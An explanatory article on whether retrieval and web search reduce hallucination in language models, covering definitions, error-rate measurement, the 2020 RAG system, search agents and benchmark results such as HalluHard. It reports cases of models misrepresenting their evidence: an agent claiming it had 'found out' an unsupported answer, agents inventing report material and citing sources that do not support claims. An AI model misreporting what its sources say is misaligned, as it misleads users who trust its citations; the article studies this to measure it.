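# Can Search and Retrieval Fix Hallucination in Language Models? The Evidence on Error Rates and the Objection about Truth

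## What hallucination is, and what looking things up is meant to change

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a fluent statement from a language model that is false or that no source supports. A chatbot may give the wrong birth date for a real person, or cite a court case that never took place, in the same tone as its correct answers. Many chatbots now search the web or a store of documents before they answer, a step called retrieval, and the companies that sell them often present it as the cure. But researchers use the word "hallucination" for several different faults, and a method that fixes one may not fix the others.

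### Next-word prediction

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to give useful answers. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one token at random, favoring likelier ones, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. A 300-word answer takes several hundred repetitions. If a user asks when the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the case that held racial segregation in public schools unconstitutional, a model might put most of its probability on "1954", some on "1955" and a little on "1952", and the software draws one of these.

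The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers, many billions of them in a large model. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the program predicts each token in an enormous body of text from the ones before it, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that came next more probable. Nothing in this procedure marks a sentence as true or false. OpenAI explained in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) that the training text supplies only positive examples of fluent language. The model therefore generates a false sentence with the same amount of computation as a true one of the same length, without checking either against the world.

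Some falsehoods are still much likelier than others. Chatbots rarely misspell a word, yet they get obscure dates wrong all the time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, worked out why this would happen even if every sentence in the training text were true. They imagined a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors, with the model's own probabilities as the judge: a statement passes as valid if its probability lies above a fixed threshold. They then proved a relation between judging and generating:

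error rate in generating ≳ 2 × error rate in judging

The sign means "at least, up to some corrections". The corrections are small when there are far more possible wrong answers than right ones and the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things occur in the training text. The judge does well on spelling because spelling follows patterns, so the bound is low. Practice on other people's birthdays doesn't help it with a missing one, because birthdays follow no pattern.

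For arbitrary facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues derived a second bound in a simplified setting. The hallucination rate after pretraining is at least about as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This follows an old intuition in statistics that many items appearing only once in a sample suggest that many others are missing from it. Country capitals, by contrast, appear often, and models seldom get them wrong. Both bounds apply only to pretraining. Later training can teach a model to abstain, meaning to decline to answer or say that it does not know.

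### Parametric memory

Parametric memory is what a model can reproduce from its trained weights, also called parameters, without looking anything up. Unlike a database, it has no entries, so nobody can open the record for *Brown* and correct the year. Thousands of sentences about the case have each slightly adjusted the same weights that the model uses for everything else. According to *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in AI systems, the weights hold knowledge as probability distributions rather than precise factual records, which leaves a model prone to error where there is little evidence.

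How well a model recalls a fact depends on the model's size and on how often the fact appeared in training, so rare facts are hard to capture. *Co-LMLM* (2026) notes this in arguing for moving facts out of the weights. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) points out that storing much of the world's knowledge in the weights takes a very large number of parameters, and that the stored facts go out of date. For example, the Supreme Court overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, its 1992 decision on abortion, in June 2022. A model whose training text ended a month earlier has only the old law in its weights, and will state it as fluently as ever.

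### Faithfulness and factuality

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) recount that the word "hallucination" entered this field through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original. Researchers on automatic summarization then adopted it for a related fault. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the document, even if that part was correct. In one of their examples, a model summarizing a news article about the race for mayor of London correctly placed the election in 2016, but the date counted as a hallucination because the article never mentions the year.

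When people began asking models questions without attaching a document, there was often no source to check the answer against, and "hallucination" increasingly came to mean factual error. Two standards are now in use, faithfulness and factuality. A statement is faithful if its source document supports it, even if that document is wrong, and factual if it is true, regardless of what any document contains.

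The two standards can disagree in either direction. Suppose a user gives a model a document about *Brown* and asks what year the Court struck down school segregation. The answer is 1954, but a model could easily say 1952, when the Court first heard argument, or 1955, when it issued a second decision on how to carry out desegregation.

| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the source** | The document dates the ruling to 1954. The answer is "1954". | The document wrongly dates the ruling to 1955. The answer is "1955". |
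| **Unsupported by the source** | The document has no date. The answer is "1954", from parametric memory. | The document has no date. The answer is "1952". |

Everyone accepts the supported "1954" and rejects the unsupported "1952". The argument is about the other two cells.

Papers disagree about whether a true but unsupported answer is a fault. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, thought it could be a virtue. In their example, a news article refers only to "Mr Juncker", and the model's summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The added title and first name are correct and help the reader. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, considers a related case, a correct statement with no support anywhere in the training data, and counts it as a hallucination because the model had no basis for it. Whether missing support matters depends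 largely on what the answer is for. A reader who only wants the year loses nothing when the model supplies "1954" from memory, but a lawyer who has to cite a source for the year cannot use a document that lacks it.

The document supports the answer "1955", but that answer conflicts with the facts about the world. Liu and colleagues illustrate this kind of conflict with a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and a question about where he lives. If the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, a summarization researcher may call the reply a hallucination, while a researcher who tests general knowledge may call it correct. Liu and colleagues propose that every test should specify what counts as true, what part of that the model can see, and which source takes precedence in a conflict. Under such a rule, "1955" is correct if the document takes precedence,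 but a hallucination copied faithfully from the document if the facts about the world do.

When an answer includes citations, those can be wrong too. In a reference failure, the cited source does not exist or the answer identifies it wrongly. In a content failure, the source exists but does not support the statement attached to it, as when an answer cites a real history of the Supreme Court for a date that is not in the book. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, a test of long conversations, count either failure as a hallucination. They classify fetching an irrelevant document separately, as a retrieval error. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of legal research tools, define hallucination more broadly, as any response that contains incorrect information or falsely asserts that a source supports a proposition. By this standard, a legal tool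 that repeats a wrong date from its own database has hallucinated.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that "hallucination" should refer only to confident errors. A wrong answer such as "I am not sure, but maybe 1955" would then not count, because readers can tell from the hedge that they should check it.

### How the definition changes an error rate

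These choices decide what number a study reports. Suppose a model answers four questions about court rulings, each from its own document, and the four responses contain ten claims between them:

| Response | Supported, true | Supported, false | Unsupported, true | Unsupported, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **All** | **5** | **1** | **3** | **1** |

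Four of the ten claims (40%) fail on faithfulness, and two (20%) fail on factuality. If we instead count responses, and a single false claim makes a response fail, then B and C fail, which is two of the four (50%).

An improvement by one standard can look like a decline by another. Suppose the developer instructs the model to leave out anything its document does not support, and the model drops the three unsupported true claims but keeps the unsupported false one. Seven claims remain. The unfaithful share drops from 40% to 14%, but the false share rises from 20% to 29%, although the model has made no new mistakes. Liu and colleagues ask what someone who announces that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" has actually measured, and readers cannot tell without the definition.

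Published figures differ in these ways. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for that model, OpenAI defined the hallucination rate as the percentage of factual claims with a minor or major error, and separately counted responses with at least one major error. In *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI again measured errors by claim and by response, but counted responses with any factual error, so the response-level figures in the two documents measure different things.

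The error rate per response depends heavily on length. If each claim is false with probability *p*, independently of the others, then a response with *n* claims contains at least one falsehood with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 2%, that is about 10% for a response with five claims and 45% for one with thirty. In practice errors tend to cluster, which lowers the figure somewhat, but a model that gives longer responses will still look worse per response than an equally accurate model that gives shorter ones. Counting errors per claim can make the model with longer responses look better than it is, because easy and obvious statements dilute its errors.

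The error rate also depends on how abstentions are counted. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines the other 30, its wrong answers make up 10% of all questions and 14% of those it attempted. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall, divides wrong answers by all questions that the model did not answer fully correctly, which here gives 10 out of 40, or 25%. This measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one. It is easy to misread as a general error rate, but a model with 95 right answers, 5 wrong ones and no abstentions would score 100%.

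### The hope placed in retrieval, and the objection

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a question, and the model writes its answer with them in its input. Magesh and colleagues compare the effect of retrieval to the difference between a closed-book and an open-book exam. Without retrieval, the model has to produce the year of *Brown* from its weights. A system with retrieval first finds the case in a database and adds the record to the text that the model continues. The model still predicts one token at a time, but "1954" becomes far more probable because it now appears in that text. An obscure case need not be harder than a famous one if the search finds it, and when the law changes, someone can update the database without changing the weights.

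The objection is that retrieval gives a model more text to work from, but no internal representation of what is true and no concern for it. Whether a model that answers from retrieved text represents truth or aims at it is therefore a separate question from how far retrieval lowers the error rate under a stated definition. A system that copies dates from a well-kept database could be right nearly every time without any concern for truth. A model might also have an internal marker that separates true statements from false ones and still answer "1955" because the document gives that year.

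## The 2020 retrieval-augmented model and the search agents that followed

Lewis, Perez and colleagues, most of them at Facebook AI Research, named retrieval-augmented generation in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). Their system connected BART, a language model with about 400 million parameters, to a searchable copy of Wikipedia, and it searched once per question. In the search agents of 2025 and 2026, the model writes the queries and can search dozens of times, so errors can enter at many more points.

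### How the 2020 model answered a question

Lewis and colleagues cut the December 2018 version of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. An encoder, a neural network that turns text into a long list of numbers called a vector, computed one vector per passage in advance. A second encoder turned each incoming question into a vector of the same length. The system scored each passage by the dot product, multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. Earlier training had given questions high dot products with passages that answer them, so a question about "segregated schools" could bring up a passage on *Brown* that contains neither word. The system fetched the highest-scoring passages, five or ten during training and up to 50 in some tests.

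It then turned the scores into weights that add up to 1, each proportional to *e* raised to the passage's score. If one of two passages scores 0.85 higher than the other, their weights are about 0.7 and 0.3. The software joined the question to each passage in turn, and BART computed how probable an answer was with that passage in view. The overall probability of the answer is a weighted sum over the fetched passages:

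*p*(answer | question) ≈ Σ *p*(passage | question) × *p*(answer | question, passage)

The vertical bar means "given". The first factor is the retriever's weight for a passage, and the second is the model's probability for the answer with that passage in its input. The result is approximate because the sum leaves out the millions of passages that the system did not fetch.

Suppose the question is when the Supreme Court decided *Brown*, and the system fetches two passages. Passage A is about the ruling and has a weight of 0.7. Passage B is about the first oral argument, in 1952, and has a weight of 0.3. With A in view the model gives "1954" a probability of 0.9, and with B in view only 0.2. The total is

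0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69

If the model gives "1954" a probability of 0.4 from parametric memory alone, retrieval has helped a lot. But the gain depends on the weights. If we swap them, the total falls to 0.41, hardly better than memory alone, and if the system retrieves only B, the total falls to 0.2, which is worse. The formula also has no term that depends on whether a passage is true. If A gave the wrong date, 1955, for the ruling, the same arithmetic could make "1955" the most likely answer.

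Lewis and colleagues trained the system on pairs of questions and answers, without labels showing which passages to fetch. They adjusted the question encoder and BART to make the right answers more probable. In the example, A contributes 0.63 of the 0.69, or 91%. That is more than its weight of 70%, so training on this pair would raise A's weight. In early experiments on writing stories, however, the retriever came to fetch the same documents whatever the input, and the model learned to ignore them. It then performed no better than BART alone.

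The formula above uses one passage at a time for the whole answer. Lewis and colleagues also built a version that takes the weighted sum separately for every token, so a sentence can combine several passages. When they asked it for a clue about Hemingway for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, it named two of his novels. Most of the weight was on a passage that mentions *A Farewell to Arms* when the model began that title, and on a different passage when it began *The Sun Also Rises*. After the first token of each title, the weights evened out, which suggests that BART could finish the titles from parametric memory. BART also completed "The Sun" correctly without any retrieval. On one test, the system answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no fetched passage contained the answer.

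The answers still depended heavily on the database. Replacing it updated the system's answers, but an old database produced outdated ones. Lewis and colleagues tested this by asking the system who held 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With a copy of Wikipedia from the matching year, the system named about 70% of the leaders correctly. With the 2018 copy, it named the 2016 leader only 12% of the time, and with the 2016 copy, it named the 2018 leader only 4% of the time.

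### Early tests of factuality

On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the system gave exactly the expected answer 44.5% of the time. A model that relied on parametric memory alone scored 34.5%, even though it had 11 billion parameters and the new system had 626 million.

For a more direct test of factuality, Lewis and colleagues had BART and the retrieval system each write *Jeopardy!* clues for the same answers. Human evaluators compared 452 pairs of clues without knowing which system had written which, and could look things up online. They found the retrieval system's clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and BART's in 7.1%. Both were good in 11.7% and both poor in 17.7%, and the evaluators reached no majority in the other 20.8%. (These figures are from the paper's table and add up to 100%, but its text puts "both factual" at 17%.) For the answer "Washington", BART falsely wrote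 that the state has the most counties in the US, while the retrieval system wrote that it is the only state named for a president. The comparison clearly favors retrieval, but it doesn't measure either system's error rate, because the more factual of two clues can still contain a mistake.

Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, measured how often models hallucinated with and without retrieval. They took conversations on topics absent from the training data, had several systems write the next reply, and evaluated 100 replies. They counted a reply as a hallucination if any of it was factually incorrect or mixed up ideas. BART alone hallucinated in 68.2% of replies, and the versions with retrieval in 7.9% to 21.5%. The retrieval versions did not achieve this by saying less, since 81% to 98% of their replies contained some correct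 information, compared with 34% of BART's.

The best system hallucinated more often when it was given more documents, in 7.9% of replies with five documents and 19.8% with 25. Shuster and colleagues also found that a system that combined documents token by token made more errors (17.0%) than one that used a single document for the whole reply (9.6%). With so few replies, chance could explain the difference between those two systems. It is less likely to explain the increase with more documents, and it cannot explain the drop from 68.2%. The evaluators were researchers from the same laboratory, which is a weakness, but it probably could not produce an effect this large.

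One of the examples shows an error that retrieval can introduce. In a conversation about the soccer player Thierry Henry, BART generated a reply that he was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. A retrieval system's output correctly gave his birth year as 1977, but also described him as the current manager of Monaco. He had held that job when Shuster and colleagues' copy of Wikipedia was made but had since lost it, so the statement was faithful to the source but no longer true.

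These experiments showed that retrieval could greatly reduce errors in small models that stored few facts. Current models store far more, so retrieval has fewer errors to remove, and the percentages from these experiments do not apply to them.

### From one search to a loop

The 2020 system fetched passages for every question, whether or not they helped, and could not search again if they didn't. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI (*WebGPT*, 2021) trained the language model GPT-3 to search and navigate the web through text. The model first imitated people doing the same task, then learned from human judgments of its answers. It also had to collect references so that people could check its accuracy more easily. Evaluators preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time.

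Later systems have made the loop longer. According to the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), research agents, including products from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, increasingly share a design in which they plan, retrieve, read, update and then write. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to three actions: searching, which returns titles, addresses and short previews called snippets; opening a page; and stopping to answer. Some products run several such loops at once. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans the work and starts other agents to search in parallel.

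The model carries out each of these actions by generating text. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prompt the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers, any search query between another, and its final answer between a third. When the model generates the marker that closes a query, the software stops it, sends the query to a search engine, pastes the results into the text and lets the model continue. The loop ends when the model generates an answer or reaches a limit on its number of actions. If it generates neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a first-person statement that the action was wrong, with a proposal to think again.

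So the model "decides" to search in the sense that the next token drawn is the marker that opens a query. Nothing outside the model checks whether it already knows the answer. Only the pasted results come from elsewhere, and Jin and colleagues excluded them from training, adjusting the weights only for tokens that the model had generated. *ReSearch* (2025), a similar system, does the same. Jin and colleagues rewarded the model only for a final answer that exactly matched the expected one. The larger of their two models did 41% better than earlier retrieval methods, but a lucky guess received the same reward as an answer supported by good evidence.

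### Where errors enter

Suppose a user asks an agent how the justices voted on overruling *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), six justices voted to uphold Mississippi's abortion law, but only five voted to overrule *Casey*. The correct answer is 5–4, although many news stories give 6–3.

| Step | Text the model generates | Example of an error |
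|---|---|---|
| Deciding to search | A marker that opens a query, or the start of an answer | It answers from parametric memory that *Casey* is still the law. |
| Writing a query | The search terms | It leaves out 2022 and gets pages on how the justices divided in 1992. |
| Opening pages | The address of a page | It opens no page and takes "6–3" from a snippet. |
| Searching again | Another query, or the start of an answer | It stops after one news story that gives only the 6–3 vote. |
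| Writing the answer | The sentences of the answer | It has a page with both votes in view but reports 6–3. |
| Attaching citations | A link or number after a claim | It correctly answers 5–4 but cites the story that gives only 6–3. |

Yu and colleagues looked for such errors in recorded runs of two models, MiroThinker-30B and GPT-5-mini, and used GPT-5 to label them. Both models are small and the questions were hard, so the counts are better evidence of where errors arise than of how often current products fail. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, poor queries were the most common problem, affecting 47 of MiroThinker's 100 runs and 41 of GPT-5-mini's. The models often repeated a failed query almost unchanged.

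A model can also put its own guess into a search query. Jin and colleagues printed a run in which their model had to name the director of a film starring Steve Cochran and the actor who played the sheriff in *Bonanza*. It correctly found that Ray Teal played the sheriff, but two searches for a film with both men failed. It then searched for a film "directed by Sam Peckinpah" that starred them. No passage had mentioned Peckinpah, so the name must have come from parametric memory. The search engine returned a passage about Peckinpah which, as printed in the paper, mentions neither actor. The model still wrote that it had "found out" that he directed both in *The Wild Bunch*, and gave his name as the answer instead of the correct one, Louis King.

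The model may also misunderstand the request before it searches. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, tested six research agents on 100 questions, most of which they had chosen because other agents hallucinated on them. The five agents whose plans they could inspect failed to address between 4% and 28% of the conditions in the questions. For example, an agent might look for jobs but ignore the user's condition that they be full-time.

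Agents sometimes fail to open the pages they need. In 17 of the BrowseComp runs, MiroThinker relied on snippets when it should have opened the source, and GPT-5-mini did so in 20. Websites also blocked automated access in 392 of MiroThinker's 4,666 steps, or about 8%. The model then has to try another page or continue with the text it already has. The software failed to parse a tool call in only 22 steps, so the mechanics of using tools are no longer much of a problem.

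Models vary greatly in how long they keep searching. On another test, XBench-DS, GPT-5-mini stopped too early in 75 of 100 runs and MiroThinker in only one. GPT-5-mini still answered 41 questions correctly, but only 19 of its runs were free of errors, so at least 22 correct answers came from flawed runs. A test that checks only the final answer would count them as successes. An agent that stops early may also guess. In another of Jin and colleagues' examples, the model had to name the award for which a book based on the article "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" was a finalist. It searched three times in nearly the same words, found nothing about an award, and answered "National Magazine Award". The expected answer was the Pulitzer Prize.

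Agents that search longer don't necessarily use the later results. Zhan and colleagues found that agents relied much more on early results, even when later ones were more relevant. The agents also ignored information that appeared in few places more often than equally relevant information that many pages repeated. This would be a problem for the *Casey* question, where the common figure is wrong.

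Mistakes can carry over from one step to the next because the model's own sentences stay in its input along with the retrieved text. Once the model had written that Peckinpah directed the film, it predicted the answer from text that included that sentence. Zhan and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of planned actions were based on an earlier hallucination. But in the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to other errors occurred in the first third of the run.

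When writing, the model may ignore evidence in its input or fill a gap from parametric memory. Yu and colleagues examined 100 long reports from each of two research agents and found claims without adequate support in 25 of the first agent's reports and 80 of the second's. The second agent tended to invent material when a report's required structure called for information it had not found. The agents also overlooked disagreements between sources or relied too heavily on one source, in 10 of the first agent's reports and 23 of the second's. Each page an agent opens can also contradict the model's memory.

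Search agents generate citations as well as claims, and either can be wrong. Zhan and colleagues found that, depending on the agent, 10% to 15% of claims had no support in any retrieved document, and another 7% to 21% had support in a retrieved document but not in the one cited. A wrongly cited claim may well be true, but a reader who follows the link will not find it there. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a report can score well on overall quality even if readers cannot verify its individual citations.

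Anthropic's system uses a separate agent to add citations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. That agent is also a language model, so it chooses a source by generating text. Software that accepts only the addresses of pages the agent has opened can prevent some reference failures, but not content failures.

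## The same questions with and without web search

The most direct way to measure the effect of search is to ask a model the same questions with and without it. On short questions with a single answer, search removes most errors. On harder questions that require citations, Fan and colleagues found that search cut one model's average hallucination rate by half, to 30%, and another's by 29%, to 38%. OpenAI reports error rates of a few percent for ChatGPT. These figures can all be right because the tests use very different questions and standards.

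### Short questions with one answer

SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5 system card that GPT-5 Thinking, a version of GPT-5 that generates intermediate reasoning before it answers, got 55% of the questions right and 40% wrong without the web. It declined the remaining 5%. Fan and colleagues reported that it got 95.1% right with web search. About 3% of the test's items are probably faulty, so the model has little room left to improve.

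Search also narrowed the gap between models. GPT-4o, an older model, got 44% right without the web, 11 points behind GPT-5 Thinking. A version of GPT-4o built for search got 90%, about five points behind.

Such questions suit retrieval because a single page often contains the whole answer, and the model only has to find and copy it. Current models are good at finding it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 91.5% on BrowseComp, the test of obscure facts on which small models wrote many poor queries, according to OpenAI's launch post.

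Google's FACTS suite tests memory and search separately. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists these scores, in percent of questions answered correctly:

| Model | Memory | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 73.2 |

The two columns come from different questions, so the 43-point difference in Claude's accuracy depends partly on which set is harder, though Hacks/Hackers roughly treat it as the effect of search. Comparing models within a column is safer. The three models are 46 points apart on memory and only 11 apart on search, the same narrowing as on SimpleQA. A low memory score doesn't necessarily mean many false answers, because declining to answer also lowers the score. AA-Omniscience, which models take without search, measures guessing separately for that reason.

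### How HalluHard works

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard because models with search were already scoring close to the maximum on tests like SimpleQA. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' study of legal research tools. In one example, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse, and a witness would testify that the mechanic said, the night before the alleged assault, that he was about to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The model has to explain whether a court would admit this testimony. For the research questions, Fan and colleagues started from papers published by 2023, half with more than 1,000 citations and half with 5 to 30. Experts in each field reviewed the questions.

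Another language model wrote a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so every conversation had three turns. Except in coding, the instructions required the answering model to cite a source inline for each factual claim.

Another automated system, the judge, then checked the citations. It extracted claims that came with a source, and Fan and colleagues sampled up to five of these per response. For each sampled claim, the judge searched the web up to five times, tried to fetch the full text of relevant pages, including PDFs, and selected the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. GPT-5-mini then checked whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either check failed, the claim counted as a hallucination.

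The checks are strict. The instructions for legal claims give the example of *Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483 (1954). If a model gets the volume, page or year wrong, the citation fails, even if any lawyer could identify the case. A claim with several parts fails if the source doesn't support every part. But admitting uncertainty about a source does not count as a hallucination.

One failed claim was about SimpleQA. A model wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper. The reference passed because the paper exists, but the content failed because SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time. A judge that only confirmed the paper's existence would have missed the error.

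To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten responses to research questions. They agreed with each other on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content decisions. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content decisions. SAFE, an earlier automatic checker that uses only search snippets, agreed with it on 81.8% of content decisions. If all of the judge's disagreements went in one direction, they could shift a content failure rate by about 12 points. A shift that large could change which of two closely scored models ranks higher, but it cannot explain the largest effects of search. The test covered only research questions, so the judge may do better or worse on law and medicine.

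### Results by field

Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without search. The figures for law, research and medicine are percentages of claims:

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
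| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Coding answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checked them for software packages and functions that do not exist, and failed the whole response if it found one. The overall average therefore combines a per-response rate for coding with rates measured in a different unit for the other fields. In the three fields with citations, search lowered Claude's average from 71.5% to 30.6% and GPT-5.2's from 60.9% to 45.7%.

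Most of the improvement came in research and medicine, where both models did very badly from memory. With search, GPT-5.2's rate in law rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Claude's in coding rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. Chance could easily produce increases of this size with at most 1,500 claims in law and 600 responses in coding, so they suggest a lack of benefit more than they suggest harm. Search can help with coding, since GPT-5.2's rate there fell by half.

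Search may have helped GPT-5.2 less in law because the model's memory was already better there. Well-known cases and rules appear often in training text, and its hallucination rate without search was less than half its rate in research or medicine. The amount of reasoning also made a large difference. Without search, the rate was 46.4% with no reasoning and 25.7% with the most reasoning, which is lower than the 35.6% with search at the default setting. But the rate didn't fall steadily as reasoning increased. It was 28.8% at the low setting and 33.5% at the medium one. Claude's rate hardly changed with the reasoning setting.

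In the fields with citations, the hallucination rate rose as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes. In research, GPT-5.2 without reasoning gave 166 wrong references in its first answers and repeated 34 of them later, while Claude repeated 10 of its 256. In coding, the rate fell from turn to turn, probably because the questions narrowed from building a program to fixing one function.

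### Real sources that do not support the claim

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also counted reference failures (invented or misidentified sources) and content failures (unsupported claims) separately. Search reduced reference failures by a similar proportion for both models, from 38.6% of claims to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. It reduced content failures much more for Claude, from 83.9% to 29.5%, than for GPT-5.2, from 73.8% to 51.6%.

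The two kinds of failure overlap, because a source that does not exist cannot support anything. If we subtract the reference failures from the overall rate for research questions, what remains is the share of claims that cite a real source, correctly identified, which does not support them:

| Model | Reference fails | Real source, no support | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
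| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

For GPT-5.2, the middle share barely changed. The model cited many more real sources with search, but about half of the claims attached to them (46.2 out of 93.6) still lacked full support, compared with about a quarter for Claude. A working link to a relevant paper is therefore weak evidence that the paper supports the claim.

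Some of the errors arose because the models could not open PDFs from links in their search results, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model could find a paper's title and abstract, cite the paper correctly, and fill in the details from parametric memory or by guessing. The judge could open PDFs, so it could catch errors in these details. A search tool that opens PDFs might remove many such failures without changing the model.

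Claude's advantage may also come partly from its sources. It cited encyclopedias much more often than GPT-5.2, which more often retrieved research papers. Encyclopedia pages are easy to open and state facts plainly, so they are easier to cite accurately. But a scientist who needs the original paper might prefer GPT-5.2's sources, as long as someone checks the claims against them.

In a side experiment, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions about obscure or invented things. Models were more likely to decline to answer when a paper or artwork was invented than when it was real but little known. Fan and colleagues suggest that real but obscure items appear in the training text enough to encourage a guess, but often not enough to make it correct. Search should help most with questions about these items, if the model searches instead of guessing.

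HalluHard is limited evidence about current products. It tested only two models with search. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini's search version because their judge could not open the links it returned, and the open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had no built-in search. To save money, they used 100 of the 250 questions in each field with citations. They did not count false statements that had no citation. All the models date from 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer generations, so the 30% and 38% apply to the search products of late 2025.

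### OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT

OpenAI's own tests include questions closer to what people ask a chatbot every day. For the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI collected prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, let the models browse the web, and had another language model look for factual errors in the responses. The results are in OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in that card:

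| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| o3, its predecessor | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5, faster version | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 12.9% | 20.6% |

GPT-5 Thinking's two rates are surprisingly close, given that its responses contained seven or eight claims on average. If 4.5% of claims were wrong independently of one another, about 29% of responses would contain an error. The actual figure is lower because the second column leaves out minor errors, and probably also because errors tend to occur together in the same responses.

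People who checked the same claims agreed with the grading model 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people had. Even so, the grader can measure a rate below 5% only roughly. The comparison between models is more dependable because the same grader assessed all of them.

OpenAI also ran public tests with browsing on and off. LongFact asks for detailed answers about concepts or about particular things, such as people and places, and FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. The model o3 listed the claims in each response and checked them on the web. The error rates per claim come from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and its companion chart, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*:

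| Test | GPT-5 Thinking, off | GPT-5 Thinking, on | o3, off | o3, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| LongFact, particular things | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Browsing helped most with biographies, where it removed about three quarters of each model's errors. On concepts, it removed about a third of GPT-5 Thinking's errors and a quarter of o3's. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about birthdays, since biographies contain many facts that follow no pattern.

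GPT-5 Thinking without browsing also made fewer errors than o3 with browsing on all three tests, so on these topics, moving to the newer model reduced errors more than adding search to the older one. That may not hold for obscure topics. On HalluHard, GPT-5 Thinking without search still had an average hallucination rate of 64.8%.

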